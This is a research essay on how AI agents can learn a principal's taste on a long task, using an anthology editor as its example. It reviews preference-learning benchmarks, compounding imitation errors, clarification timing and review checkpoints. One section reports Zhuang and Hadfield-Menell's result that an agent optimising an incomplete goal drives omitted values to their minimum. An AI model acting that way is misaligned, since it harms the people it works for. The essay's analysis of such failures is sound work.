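Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF and VPL with five, ten and twenty answers, on a measure where chance is 50%. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%. Bose and colleagues also noticed that VPL improved little with more examples, and that its numbers for each person barely changed. A method that does well with five answers may therefore gain little from most of the editor's thirty.

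P-GenRM's accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one of a person's past choices, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A model trained on the same population, with no data about the individual, scored 67.2%, so P-GenRM needed three past choices to do better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test more than four, so the levelling off may reflect their method more than how much a model can learn from a person's choices.

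Three two-way answers can distinguish at most eight tastes, so P-GenRM may mainly be recognising broad types of user. But similar users' preferences were a poor substitute for the person's own. The model reached 66.9% using only eight similar users. Its best result, 75.9%, came from averaging 16 scores generated for the person with eight generated for similar users.

The fairest test of a method that learns from a person is to compare it with a model that has no data about that person. The table shows five such comparisons, all with real people. PRISM is a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated AI responses.

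| Test | Examples per person | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Same test, with more data from other people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 3 | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% |

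The two Reddit results show that general and personal data can substitute for each other. When the 20 other people supplied 150 examples each instead of 100, the impersonal model improved by four points, and the benefit of personal data fell from six points to two.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four examples. Zhang and colleagues gained only two points with three examples, although they used a different selection of the data. Their model reasons before it scores, so its lead over the impersonal model may not come entirely from personal data. A gain of two to ten points means 40 to 200 more correct choices for an agent making 2,000.

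### Finding one good option

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called UserAlign on 960 people recruited online. Each participant had one request, such as a dinner suggestion or concept art for a videogame hero, for which an AI model had prepared 20 texts or 40 images.

UserAlign describes each option with 64 or 512 numbers from an existing model and assumes that the person's utility is a weighted sum of them. It shows the person the option that looks best so far beside the one that might beat it by the most. It then treats the person's choice as certainly correct and rules out all weights that conflict with it. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but it is optimistic because people often contradict themselves. If the choices rule out every set of weights, the method uses its best estimate.

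At the end, participants compared the chosen option with the AI model's standard response. Half of them chose by their own taste. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen option.

| How the option was chosen | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the answers | 44% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| From answers to random comparisons | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
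| UserAlign | 79% | 86% | 80% | 82% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of six to eight points. UserAlign's lead for food after ten comparisons is fairly convincing, but its lead for images could be due to chance. For the other participants, who played an assigned character, UserAlign's success rate with images rose to 90% after 20 comparisons. People may answer more consistently for a simple character than for themselves, which is a reason for caution about role-play tests.

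The results show that a few comparisons can find a good option in a small pool. But the final option had probably already won at least one of that person's comparisons, so the results don't show that UserAlign can predict what a person will think of something new. UserAlign also starts again with each request, so at five comparisons per decision, the editor's thirty answers would cover six decisions. Five comparisons each might be worthwhile for a few decisions that shape the book, but not for forty headnotes.

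### Seven quantum researchers

Fan and colleagues tested whether 15 comparisons could teach a model how one expert's taste differs from that of the rest of the field. They had an AI model rewrite published papers on quantum algorithms as research proposals, turning the results into aims. A language model then scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Seven researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals and said how confident they were. The method learned from 15 of each researcher's answers and was tested on predicting the other 10.

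It starts with a population model that weights the six criteria and adds rules for particular circumstances. This model is based on votes by three AI models, not a survey of researchers. The AI models had access to evidence of how the field had received each paper, including its citations, and voted on which proposal in each pair was better. During training, a "teacher" model with access to this later evidence also improved the instructions for scoring proposals without revealing any outcomes. The team calls this privileged hindsight distillation.

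To personalise the model, the method adjusts the six weights to fit the researcher's 15 answers. It then looks for personal rules that explain the remaining mistakes. It tests each rule by predicting every answer from the other 14, and keeps the rule only if it corrects at least one prediction without making any correct prediction wrong.

The score is a form of both-order accuracy that gives more weight to answers the researcher was confident about.

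| Method | Score for the seven researchers |
|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | 0.477 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.479 |
| CIPHER | 0.524 |
| LoRe | 0.595 |
| VPL | 0.629 |
| FSPO | 0.642 |
| Population model, no personal data | 0.680 |
| Population model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Full method, with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The full method beat putting examples in the prompt by 0.214, but the population model beat it by 0.201 without any answers from the researcher. About 94% of the advantage therefore did not come from learning an individual's taste.

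The remaining gap, between 0.680 and 0.693, is equivalent to about one more correct answer out of 70 (seven researchers with 10 test answers each). Each score has a margin of error of at least 0.11 either way. Both versions were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but not precise enough. If personalising the model changed only ten of its 70 predictions, chance alone would typically shift the number of correct answers by about three. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm.

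The low score for examples in the prompt is also weaker evidence against that approach than it seems. A language model that reads both proposals together can change its choice when they swap places, and it loses credit each time it does. The full method can't lose credit this way because it scores each proposal separately.

The researchers' answers did contain useful information. A version that began with random weights and unimproved scoring instructions reached 0.670 after learning from the same 15 answers, almost as high as the population model. Combining the two sources added little, so the answers probably provided mostly information that was already in the population model. The choice of starting point mattered more than the personal data. When other general judges replaced the population model, the final score ranged from 0.583 to 0.667, and the citation-trained model of Tong and colleagues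 gave 0.644.

With a weaker language model, the 15 answers raised the score from 0.538 to 0.613. But the score fell from 0.648 to 0.599 between the 13th and 14th answers, which shows how unstable results from so few people are.

An overall score can hide whether a model has learned one person's taste, because a general model also does well wherever people agree. Two of the researchers judged the same ten test pairs and disagreed on five. A model that makes the same prediction for both people gets exactly one of the two answers right on each of those five pairs, or five of the ten answers in total. The personalised versions got eight right and matched both researchers on three of the five pairs. Adjusting the weights alone matched both on only one, so the personal rules seem to have helped.

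This is the study's most direct evidence that a few answers can reveal how one expert differs from another, but it is weak. Fan and colleagues present the two researchers as an illustration, and if two models guessed independently, both would be right on the same three or more of five such pairs about 10% of the time. Over all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other. That is a net gain of three, while the net gain across all seven researchers was equivalent to about one. Unless the confidence weights explain the difference, personalisation made predictions slightly worse overall for the other five.

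The results for simulated researchers come from a larger sample but are mixed. For 50 based on real researchers' publication histories, the score rose from 0.537 to 0.588, or about 25 more correct answers out of 500. For another 50, whose preferences the team constructed from trade-offs between criteria, it rose only from 0.592 to 0.593. This second group should have been the easiest to learn about, since weights on the criteria were enough to describe their preferences.

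The team also built the method into a website where 20 researchers from several fields explored possible projects. When the full method and a model with examples in its prompt recommended different proposals, and the researcher engaged more with one of them, the full method had recommended that one 68% of the time. The team didn't compare the full method with the population model in this test, so the result doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

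### From familiar choices to new work

All these tests are easier than the anthology in at least one way. In the quantum study, the same proposals could appear in both the learning and test pairs. A researcher who has already picked a proposal over two others will probably pick it again, and a model can predict that without learning the reason for the preference. Bose and colleagues used people's choices between Reddit summaries to predict more choices of the same kind, but the agent's later choices won't all be about essays.

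Fan and colleagues tested whether learned tastes transfer between research fields, but only with simulated researchers. When the method applied tastes learned from quantum research to other fields, its win rate against putting examples in the prompt fell from 67% to 58%. Its advantage over two other methods barely changed.

Simulated users can also make a method look better than it is when they fit its assumptions. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' main tests, each simulated user had two traits from a list of 14, such as liking formal and concise responses, so a model with a few dimensions was bound to suit them. Bose and colleagues created simulated users whose preferences were weighted sums of the outputs of ten scoring models. LoRe predicted 93% to 96% of these users' choices, compared with 66% to 71% for real people.

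The agent also has to write headnotes, and predicting which of two headnotes the editor prefers is easier than writing a third that the editor would like more. Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to testing the writing task, with 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred personalised responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Each personalised response was a revision of the standard one. The volunteers never saw a revision made for somebody else, so the result may partly reflect changes that most people would like.

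An agent can write many drafts and pick the one its model of the editor scores highest. This helps even when the model is only modestly accurate. Suppose the model predicts 70% of the editor's choices between two drafts, and both its scores and the editor's follow a bell curve. The editor would then prefer the model's pick from 20 drafts to a random draft about 80% of the time.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that language models often already produce a well-matched draft, and that the hard part is recognising it. They generated 64 responses to each request and measured how closely the wording of each response matched what the user had actually written. General-purpose scoring models captured at most 23% of the improvement available from picking the closest match. A much smaller model, trained on the user's history to recognise close matches, did better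 on all nine datasets. Steering a single draft as the model wrote it usually worked only about as well as picking the best of two to four drafts.

Their measure probably overstates the possible gain. The closest match in a larger pool tends to be closer by chance alone, and two measures of shared wording agreed on the best response in only 12% to 37% of pools. No reader judged whether the selected responses were better, and an editor can like a draft that shares few words with what they would have written.

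Choosing from a pool of drafts also can't produce an idea that none of them contains. If all 20 headnotes begin with the writer's date of birth, the agent won't find one that begins with the quarrel that prompted the essay. Producing more drafts gives the agent more variety, but also more chances to pick one that its model scores too high.

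## What a long task adds

An agent that matches 85% of the editor's choices will differ from the editor on about 300 of the anthology's 2,000 decisions. Most of these differences are easy to fix. If a headnote is too long, the editor can shorten it without changing the rest of the book. At five minutes each, 300 such fixes would take 25 hours, a small part of a six-month job.

Mistakes in the twenty decisions that shape the rest are harder to repair. If the agent gets each decision right 95% of the time, it gets all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and on average it gets one wrong. If each shapes an equal share of the other 1,980 decisions, one mistake affects 99 of them. The agent may have to redo even the ones it made well, because they suit a book the principal didn't want.

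| Match rate on each of the twenty | Chance that all twenty are right | Chance if the editor decides ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 20% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

The bottom row may be unattainable. If an editor repeats 90% of their choices, no agent can match the editor more than 95% of the time, although people are probably more consistent about large decisions than small ones.

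The table also assumes that the agent's errors are independent, but one misunderstanding can cause several. In the extreme case, a single misunderstanding would cause every error, and the agent would have a 95% chance of getting all twenty right and a 5% chance of getting all twenty wrong. The average would still be one error per book, but the editor would usually get a good book and occasionally a useless one.

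The agent can't avoid the problem by asking about all twenty in the first week, because some of the questions don't exist yet. For example, it can't ask which side of the argument should open the book until it knows that the book will argue a case. Its later decisions also depend on its earlier ones, so an early mistake may leave it with choices that the editor would never have had to make.

### When one departure leads to others

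Researchers in robotics have studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. If the learner then works alone for T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

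The square comes from the steps after the first mistake. By step t, the chance that the learner has made at least one mistake is at most tε. A mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training doesn't help and it may make a mistake on every remaining step. Summing tε over T steps gives about T²ε/2.

Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of departing from what the editor would choose on each call until its first departure, and then departs on every later call. It makes about 5 departures on average over 100 calls and about 19 over 200, nearly four times as many for twice the work. Over 2,000 calls, it averages more than 1,100. If departures had no effect on later calls, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 2.

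This is the worst case, and how close a real task comes to it depends on how much each choice changes the later ones. Ross and colleagues tested three tasks. In a racing game set on a track that floats in space, a program learned to steer from a human expert's laps. More laps from the expert didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. In handwriting recognition, where the program used each letter it read to help read the next, mistakes mattered much less. A program trained only with correct previous letters read 83.6% of letters correctly, and better training raised this only to 85.5%.

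The better training method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains a learner on the expert's own choices. The learner then acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The method adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new learner on everything, and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, the program in the racing game never fell off the track.

With this kind of feedback, the extra cost can grow in proportion to T. The bound is uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But when one mistake can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

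For most decisions in the anthology, u is small. An overlong headnote, for example, affects only that headnote. For the twenty decisions that shape the rest, u can reach a hundred decisions or more, so feedback on later work can't fully make up for getting one of them wrong.

The editor also can't give as much feedback as DAgger needs. One lap of the racing game produced about 1,000 situations for the expert to label, and the editor has offered 30 answers. But the agent can save some questions for situations that its own choices have produced. If it has moved a long essay to the front of the book, it learns more by asking how to follow that essay than by asking about an opening the editor would have chosen anyway.

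### Working hard towards an incomplete list

An agent that understands why the editor makes a choice should cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that only copies the editor's choices. For example, a program given the goal of moving Mario right would have a reason to make him jump even when he is standing against a wall. But an agent that pursues the editor's values needs a list of them, and that list is probably incomplete.

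Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how much harm an incomplete list of preferences can do. In their model, the principal cares about L features of the world and always wants more of each, but all the features draw on the same limited resources. The agent's goal includes only some of these features, and the agent keeps optimizing for that goal as long as it can.

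Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a listed one, so the process would not yet have settled.

Suppose the agent has 100 hours to divide among four qualities of the anthology: argument, prose, variety and accuracy. The value of each quality to the editor is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The agent's list includes only argument and prose. At the start, those two get 10 hours each and the other two get 40 each.

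| Hours each on argument and prose | Hours each on variety and accuracy | Agent's score | Value to the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score rises throughout. The book also gets better at first, because argument and prose had too little time, but it gets worse once they have too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example with the same arithmetic, in which a website recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their system optimizes only the first two. The overall value rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two of the four the system optimizes.

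The losses in the table are limited because the agent can't spend less than zero hours on anything. The paper's main theorem concerns features that can get much worse, such as the contributors' goodwill. The agent will eventually push the outcome below any level of value the principal names if two conditions hold. An omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and no change to the world can continue indefinitely without becoming impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the example usually satisfy the second condition.

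The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim that an almost complete list of values can still lead to disaster, but it applies only partly to the anthology. Some omitted features don't compete with the listed ones. If new writers also tend to argue clearly, an agent that looks for clear argument will find new writers without trying. The agent also can't improve its score forever when it chooses forty essays from a longlist of 400. It comes closer to the theorem's conditions when it rewrites a headnote a hundred times and keeps the version that scores highest. And an agent with a good prior gives accuracy at least a little weight even if the editor never mentions it, whereas the agent in the theorem gives omitted features none.

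One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is for the agent to leave every omitted feature unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is difficult because the agent has to know what those features are. For the anthology, the agent could do this roughly by following normal practice on anything the editor hasn't mentioned.

The other remedy is for the principal to keep updating the list so that it always contains the features where more effort would help most. In the example, the editor would list argument and prose at first, then stop the agent or change the list when all four qualities had 25 hours. A list of no more than two features can therefore work if the editor updates it in time. This is guaranteed to work only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the principal checks the work. If the agent might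 destroy a great deal of one feature for a tiny gain in another, the principal can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. When the two remedies are combined, so that the agent leaves everything off the list alone and the list always contains the features where extra effort would help most and least, the process reaches the best possible outcome.

### Missing information, early and late

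Incomplete instructions cause trouble even when an agent isn't pushing anything to extremes. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could do with full instructions and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. The missing piece might be the goal, a constraint such as a threshold, an input such as a file's location, or background knowledge. When they ran agents on every version, all the attempts failed in some versions, the results varied in others, and in others the agents filled the gap correctly every time.

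The final set has 285 versions, drawn from three existing benchmarks. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on two of these benchmarks, which test how well agents use software tools and repair code. The agents in the last column could question a simulated user.

| Task and model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
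| Tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Code repair, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss in tool use. On code, Sonnet gained nothing from being allowed to ask, but it asked in only 11% of its attempts. The size of the losses is weak evidence about everyday instructions, because the team chose tasks that models had already solved and, for half of the tool-use versions, chose gaps that made the task fail.

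Replacing a detail in the instructions with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents often made a confident guess when they might otherwise have noticed the gap. How many questions agents asked also depended on what they were told about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts and gained 17 points on a measure of partial progress. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked more than twice as many questions (266), but its gain was only about half as large again, at 26 points.

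All these tasks have a test for success, which makes the gaps easier to notice than gaps in what the agent knows about the principal's taste. An agent may get an error message if it looks for a file in the wrong place, but if it wrongly assumes the editor likes long headnotes, it can write all forty without any sign that something is wrong.

An answer may also come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points in 84 of the LHAW versions. They set each point relative to the number of actions an agent normally took with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves, so the experiment isolated the effect of timing. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

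| Task and missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | .80 | .78 | .50 | .44 | .39 | .39 | .40 |
| Tool use, input | .57 | .46 | .36 | .36 | .32 | .25 | .33 |
| Code repair, goal | .83 | .86 | .81 | .67 | .81 | .71 | .46 |
| Code repair, constraint | .81 | .81 | .74 | .74 | .74 | .68 | .56 |

In tool use, agents that learned the goal at 10% of the task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but learning it at 70% didn't help. According to the paper's abstract, information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, but about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30%. The abstract also states that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none, but this is clearly true only for clarifying inputs at 90% of the task in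 tool use. In code repair, information about goals, constraints and inputs helped at every point tested.

The top row is based on only 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop from .78 to .50 is a difference of five combinations. The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "at 10%" meant after one or two. The editor therefore can't tell from this result whether the important answers are due in the first two weeks or the first two months.

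Gulati and colleagues' explanation carries over to other tasks better than the percentages do. The value of an answer at time t is at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of the work so far that depended on the missing information and can't be undone. A programmer can rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped there. Much of the work on the anthology can also be undone, because the agent can swap essays until the book goes to press. But it can't easily recover fees paid for reprint rights or withdraw an invitation to a writer. The agent should therefore ask a question before it makes a commitment that depends on the answer, however early or late that is.

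The models in the study didn't do this on their own. In a separate test with 100 sessions for each model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may ask earlier.

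### Choosing a direction before the evidence is in

Even an agent that knows exactly what the editor wants can choose a direction that doesn't produce it. Pan and colleagues measured the ability to predict which direction will work better, using Taste-Bench, a set of 502 decision forks from programming and machine-learning research. In 172 of them, two attempts at the same task went in different directions and one did better. In the other 330, an agent took one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. Two people reviewed a sample of the forks with the results visible, and they agreed with the benchmark's answer in 98.8% of the cases where they thought one direction was clearly better.

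GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest both-order accuracy of the 14 models, at 59.7%. All the models date from September 2026 or earlier. Stronger ones have come out since, but no scores for them appear to be public, so the figure may understate what current models can do.

Pan and colleagues also had a model judge how far ahead someone at each fork would need to see to tell which direction was better.

| What makes the better direction clear | Forks | Average accuracy | Share that are detours |
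|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in view | 158 | 62.3% | 47% |
| Hints already in view | 219 | 42.9% | 74% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 88% |
| A later check or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 65% |

The models scored 21.0% on the hardest forks, well below the 50% that consistent guessing would score. One likely reason is how the team collected the forks. Every detour starts with an agent choosing the worse direction, so a model with similar tendencies will make the same mistake. Such forks are harder than a typical decision, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. But detours don't explain the whole decline, because they are less common among the hardest forks than in the two middle groups.

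More time to think didn't help. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed its accuracy by 0.2 points. The models reasoned longest about the hardest forks and still did worst on them, which suggests that they did not yet have the information they needed.

The study also gives evidence that a few decisions can determine how a long task turns out. A small model succeeded on 14.6% of 41 programming tasks. With notes on the right direction at each known fork, it succeeded on 39.0%, although the notes came from earlier attempts at the same tasks and may have helped in other ways too. Advice from a second small model, trained to judge forks from other tasks, raised the success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Training on recorded outcomes can therefore improve foresight.

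Every fork in Taste-Bench has an agreed aim, such as passing the tests, and the agent only has to choose how to achieve it. Taste-Bench therefore doesn't measure whether an agent knows what a principal likes. But the anthology's editor has to supply the aim. Suppose the editor wants readers to feel that the essays are answering one another, and the agent could arrange them by date or by subject. The agent needs to know the editor's taste to understand the aim, and it needs foresight to tell which arrangement will achieve it. That may not be clear until the agent has drafted half the headnotes.

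An agent that is weak at either knowing what the editor wants or predicting how to produce it benefits less from being good at the other. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of knowing which of two effects the editor wants, and an 80% chance of knowing which of two arrangements produces it. It picks the right arrangement 74% of the time, including the 2% of cases where two mistakes cancel out. Asking the editor about the aim would raise this only to 80%, even if the answer removed all doubt. The agent can make up for poor predictions by trying both arrangements on a few essays before it commits to one. When the editor chooses between the two samples, the agent also learns about the editor's taste.

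### A research agent with a taste profile

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system a profile of one researcher's taste and left it to run a long series of experiments. The system trained simulated four-legged robots to cross a room full of obstacles, and the aim was to find methods that still worked when the room was more crowded than in training. An earlier version of the system had drifted towards small refinements of whatever was already scoring best.

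The profile began with twelve statements of the researcher's convictions. An AI interviewer then looked for gaps in it and asked about the researcher's values and ways of reasoning, following each answer with a deeper question. The finished profile has 54 entries, 42 of them from the interviews. Most entries pair a view with the reason for it and a level of confidence. One records that the researcher doesn't count a score as a real result without an explanation of the mechanism behind it. To protect the researcher's privacy, the interviews also produced an invented life story that fits the real views.

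The system consulted the profile when it had to decide what to read, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and what to pursue next. Each time, a program found the entries related to the question, and a language model used them to answer on the researcher's behalf. The profile didn't change during the run, so the taste the researcher had already stated guided 45 experiments.

The team also ran the system without the profile, for 34 experiments. Both versions had to write down a prediction before each experiment and couldn't change it afterwards. This rule seems to have been enough to stop the drift. Each version recorded about three-quarters of its hypotheses as false. The version without the profile once counted an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because it had predicted at least 3.

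The profile didn't improve scores overall. The best robot trained without it scored 91.0 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for the best one trained with it. The version with the profile reached 92.4 by adding a filter to an already trained robot, but the team chose the best of five filter settings using the same tests that produced the score.

The profile seemed to change where the system looked for improvements. It lists four places to search, including changes made to a robot after training. The version with the profile tried such changes in five experiments, and the other version never did. The version with the profile also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other version diagnosed the same fault in its training data seven times. But some of the profile's own suggestions were among the failures that used the most resources, and its predictions of results were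 often wrong. One would expect this if the profile conveyed the researcher's taste without adding any foresight.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different person ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the operators. Both versions started with rules that already reflected much of the researcher's taste, such as the requirement to explain mechanisms, and this overlap could hide part of the profile's effect. The study covered only one researcher and one subject, so it can't show how well the method would work for anyone else.

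It does show that a profile short enough for its owner to read in one sitting can be used to answer questions throughout a long project. But the team never asked the researcher to make the same decisions independently, so there is no match rate to show whether the answers were right. An editor could check this with little effort by answering a few of the agent's questions without seeing the profile's answers, then comparing the two.

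## Reviewing the work along the way

An editor who can't say what makes a good headnote may still recognise one. They can let the agent work, keep what they like and correct the rest, instead of specifying their taste in advance. This suits work that is much quicker to judge than to produce. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, they said they mostly delegated tasks whose results they could easily check, and kept design decisions that needed "taste" for themselves. Many expected that boundary to move as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since those interviews in August 2025.

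An editor can judge a headnote in a minute or two, but judging a selection of forty essays takes far longer, because the editor can't tell whether the agent left out something better without reading the rejected essays. If each of the 400 essays on the longlist has 5,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute takes about 133 hours.

### Learning from corrections

The agent can learn from corrections as well as carry them out. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, which introduced CIPHER, a method that keeps notes on a user's edits. They measure the user's effort by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's draft into the user's final version. The agent tries to keep the total low over a long series of tasks.

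In CIPHER's tests, GPT-4 simulated users whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. CLIPR's written rules later outperformed CIPHER's notes.

Each edit also works as a comparison, since the editor presumably prefers the new version to the old one. If the editor rewrites ten headnotes, the agent gains ten comparisons without using any of its thirty questions. But it still has to work out why the editor made each change. An editor who replaces a headnote's first sentence may dislike openings that give a date of birth, or may have noticed that the date was wrong.

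Text that the editor leaves alone is weaker evidence, because they may have liked it, skimmed it or decided that it wasn't worth fixing. Edits therefore teach the agent most about things that are easy to change. An editor who dislikes the plan of the book is unlikely to rearrange forty essays by hand. They may polish the headnotes instead, and the agent won't learn that they dislike the plan.

### Discretion under incomplete instructions

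Economists have studied how much freedom to give an agent when nobody can write complete instructions. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström considered a principal who sets limits and lets a better-informed agent choose within them. Suppose the ideal length of a headnote is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 500 words, depending on the essay. The agent knows the ideal length for each essay but is paid by the word, so it would like to write 50 words more. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the editor's best policy is a limit of 450 words. A lower limit would shorten too many headnotes that ought to be long, and a higher one would allow too much padding. The limit should be tighter when the agent's interests differ more from the editor's.

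A loyal agent doesn't pad the work, but limits are still useful where it knows little about the editor's taste. For example, the editor might let it handle footnotes as it sees fit but require approval for any change to the plan of the book.

Requiring approval doesn't ensure that the editor makes the decision. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A principal who hasn't studied the options will usually accept the recommendation of an agent who has studied them, provided their interests are close enough. If the editor has time to study one decision in ten and approves the agent's recommendation on the other nine, the agent has real authority over those nine.

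Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the economics of contracts to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom and law supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such terms to rely on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems also need some way to fill gaps in their instructions from a community's norms. An agent working on an anthology can use norms to infer what most editors would want, but it has to learn what is particular to this editor's taste by asking or from the editor's reactions to the work.

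### Where to put the checkpoints

A review is worth holding when the work it can be expected to save exceeds the time it takes:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent has taken a wrong direction, q is the chance that the editor would notice it in a review, L is the extra work lost if the mistake is found later instead of now, and c is the work the review takes. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as hours.

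Suppose the anthology takes the agent 1,000 hours, or half an hour for each of its 2,000 calls. A mistake in one of the twenty decisions that shape the rest affects about 99 later calls, or about 50 hours of work. The table assumes the editor notices 90% of wrong directions.

| What the editor reviews | Chance it is wrong | Extra work lost if found later | Expected saving | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
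| One of the twenty shaping decisions | 5% | 50 hours | 2.25 hours | 30 minutes |
| The first headnote, before the agent writes 39 more like it | 15% | 3.25 hours | 26 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A later headnote | 15% | None | None | 5 minutes |

A later headnote takes five minutes to fix whether the editor sees it in March or August, so there is no reason to interrupt the work for it. The editor can read all the headnotes together at the end. The first one is worth reviewing before the agent continues, because the agent may repeat its faults 39 times.

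The agent should stop for review at each of the twenty decisions unless it is about 99% sure of the answer. Reviewing all twenty would take 10 hours of the editor's time and save 45 hours of the agent's on average. This treats their hours as equally valuable, but the reviews would still be worthwhile if the editor's hour were worth four of the agent's. If an AI agent can redo 50 hours of work overnight, the lost hours hardly matter, and the editor should review only the decisions that lead to something irreversible, such as paying for reprint rights. As with questions, a review is most useful just before the irreversible step.

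An editor who doesn't know where the shaping decisions will fall could hold reviews at regular intervals instead. If each review takes c hours, and wrong turns occur at a rate of λ per hour and spoil all the work until the next review, the best interval is √(2c/λ). Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. With one wrong turn expected in 1,000 hours and half-hour reviews, the interval is about 32 hours. The reviews would take about 16 hours in total, and the agent would lose another 16 hours of work on average, even if the editor never missed a mistake. Reviewing the twenty decisions would use about 15 hours in total, including the work lost to mistakes the editor missed. Working out in advance which decisions will shape the book is therefore worth some effort, with a few regular reviews in case the agent has overlooked one.

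### The price of attention

The rule treats the chance of noticing a mistake as fixed, but it depends on how much the editor has to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the estimates by department: 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

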